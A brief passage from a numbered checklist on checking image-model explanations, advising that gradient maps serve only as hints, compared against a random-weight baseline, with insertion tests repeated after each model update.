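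7. Use gradient maps only to suggest where to look, and include a map from a network with random weights.
8. Keep the test images and edits, and repeat the insertion test after every update to the model.
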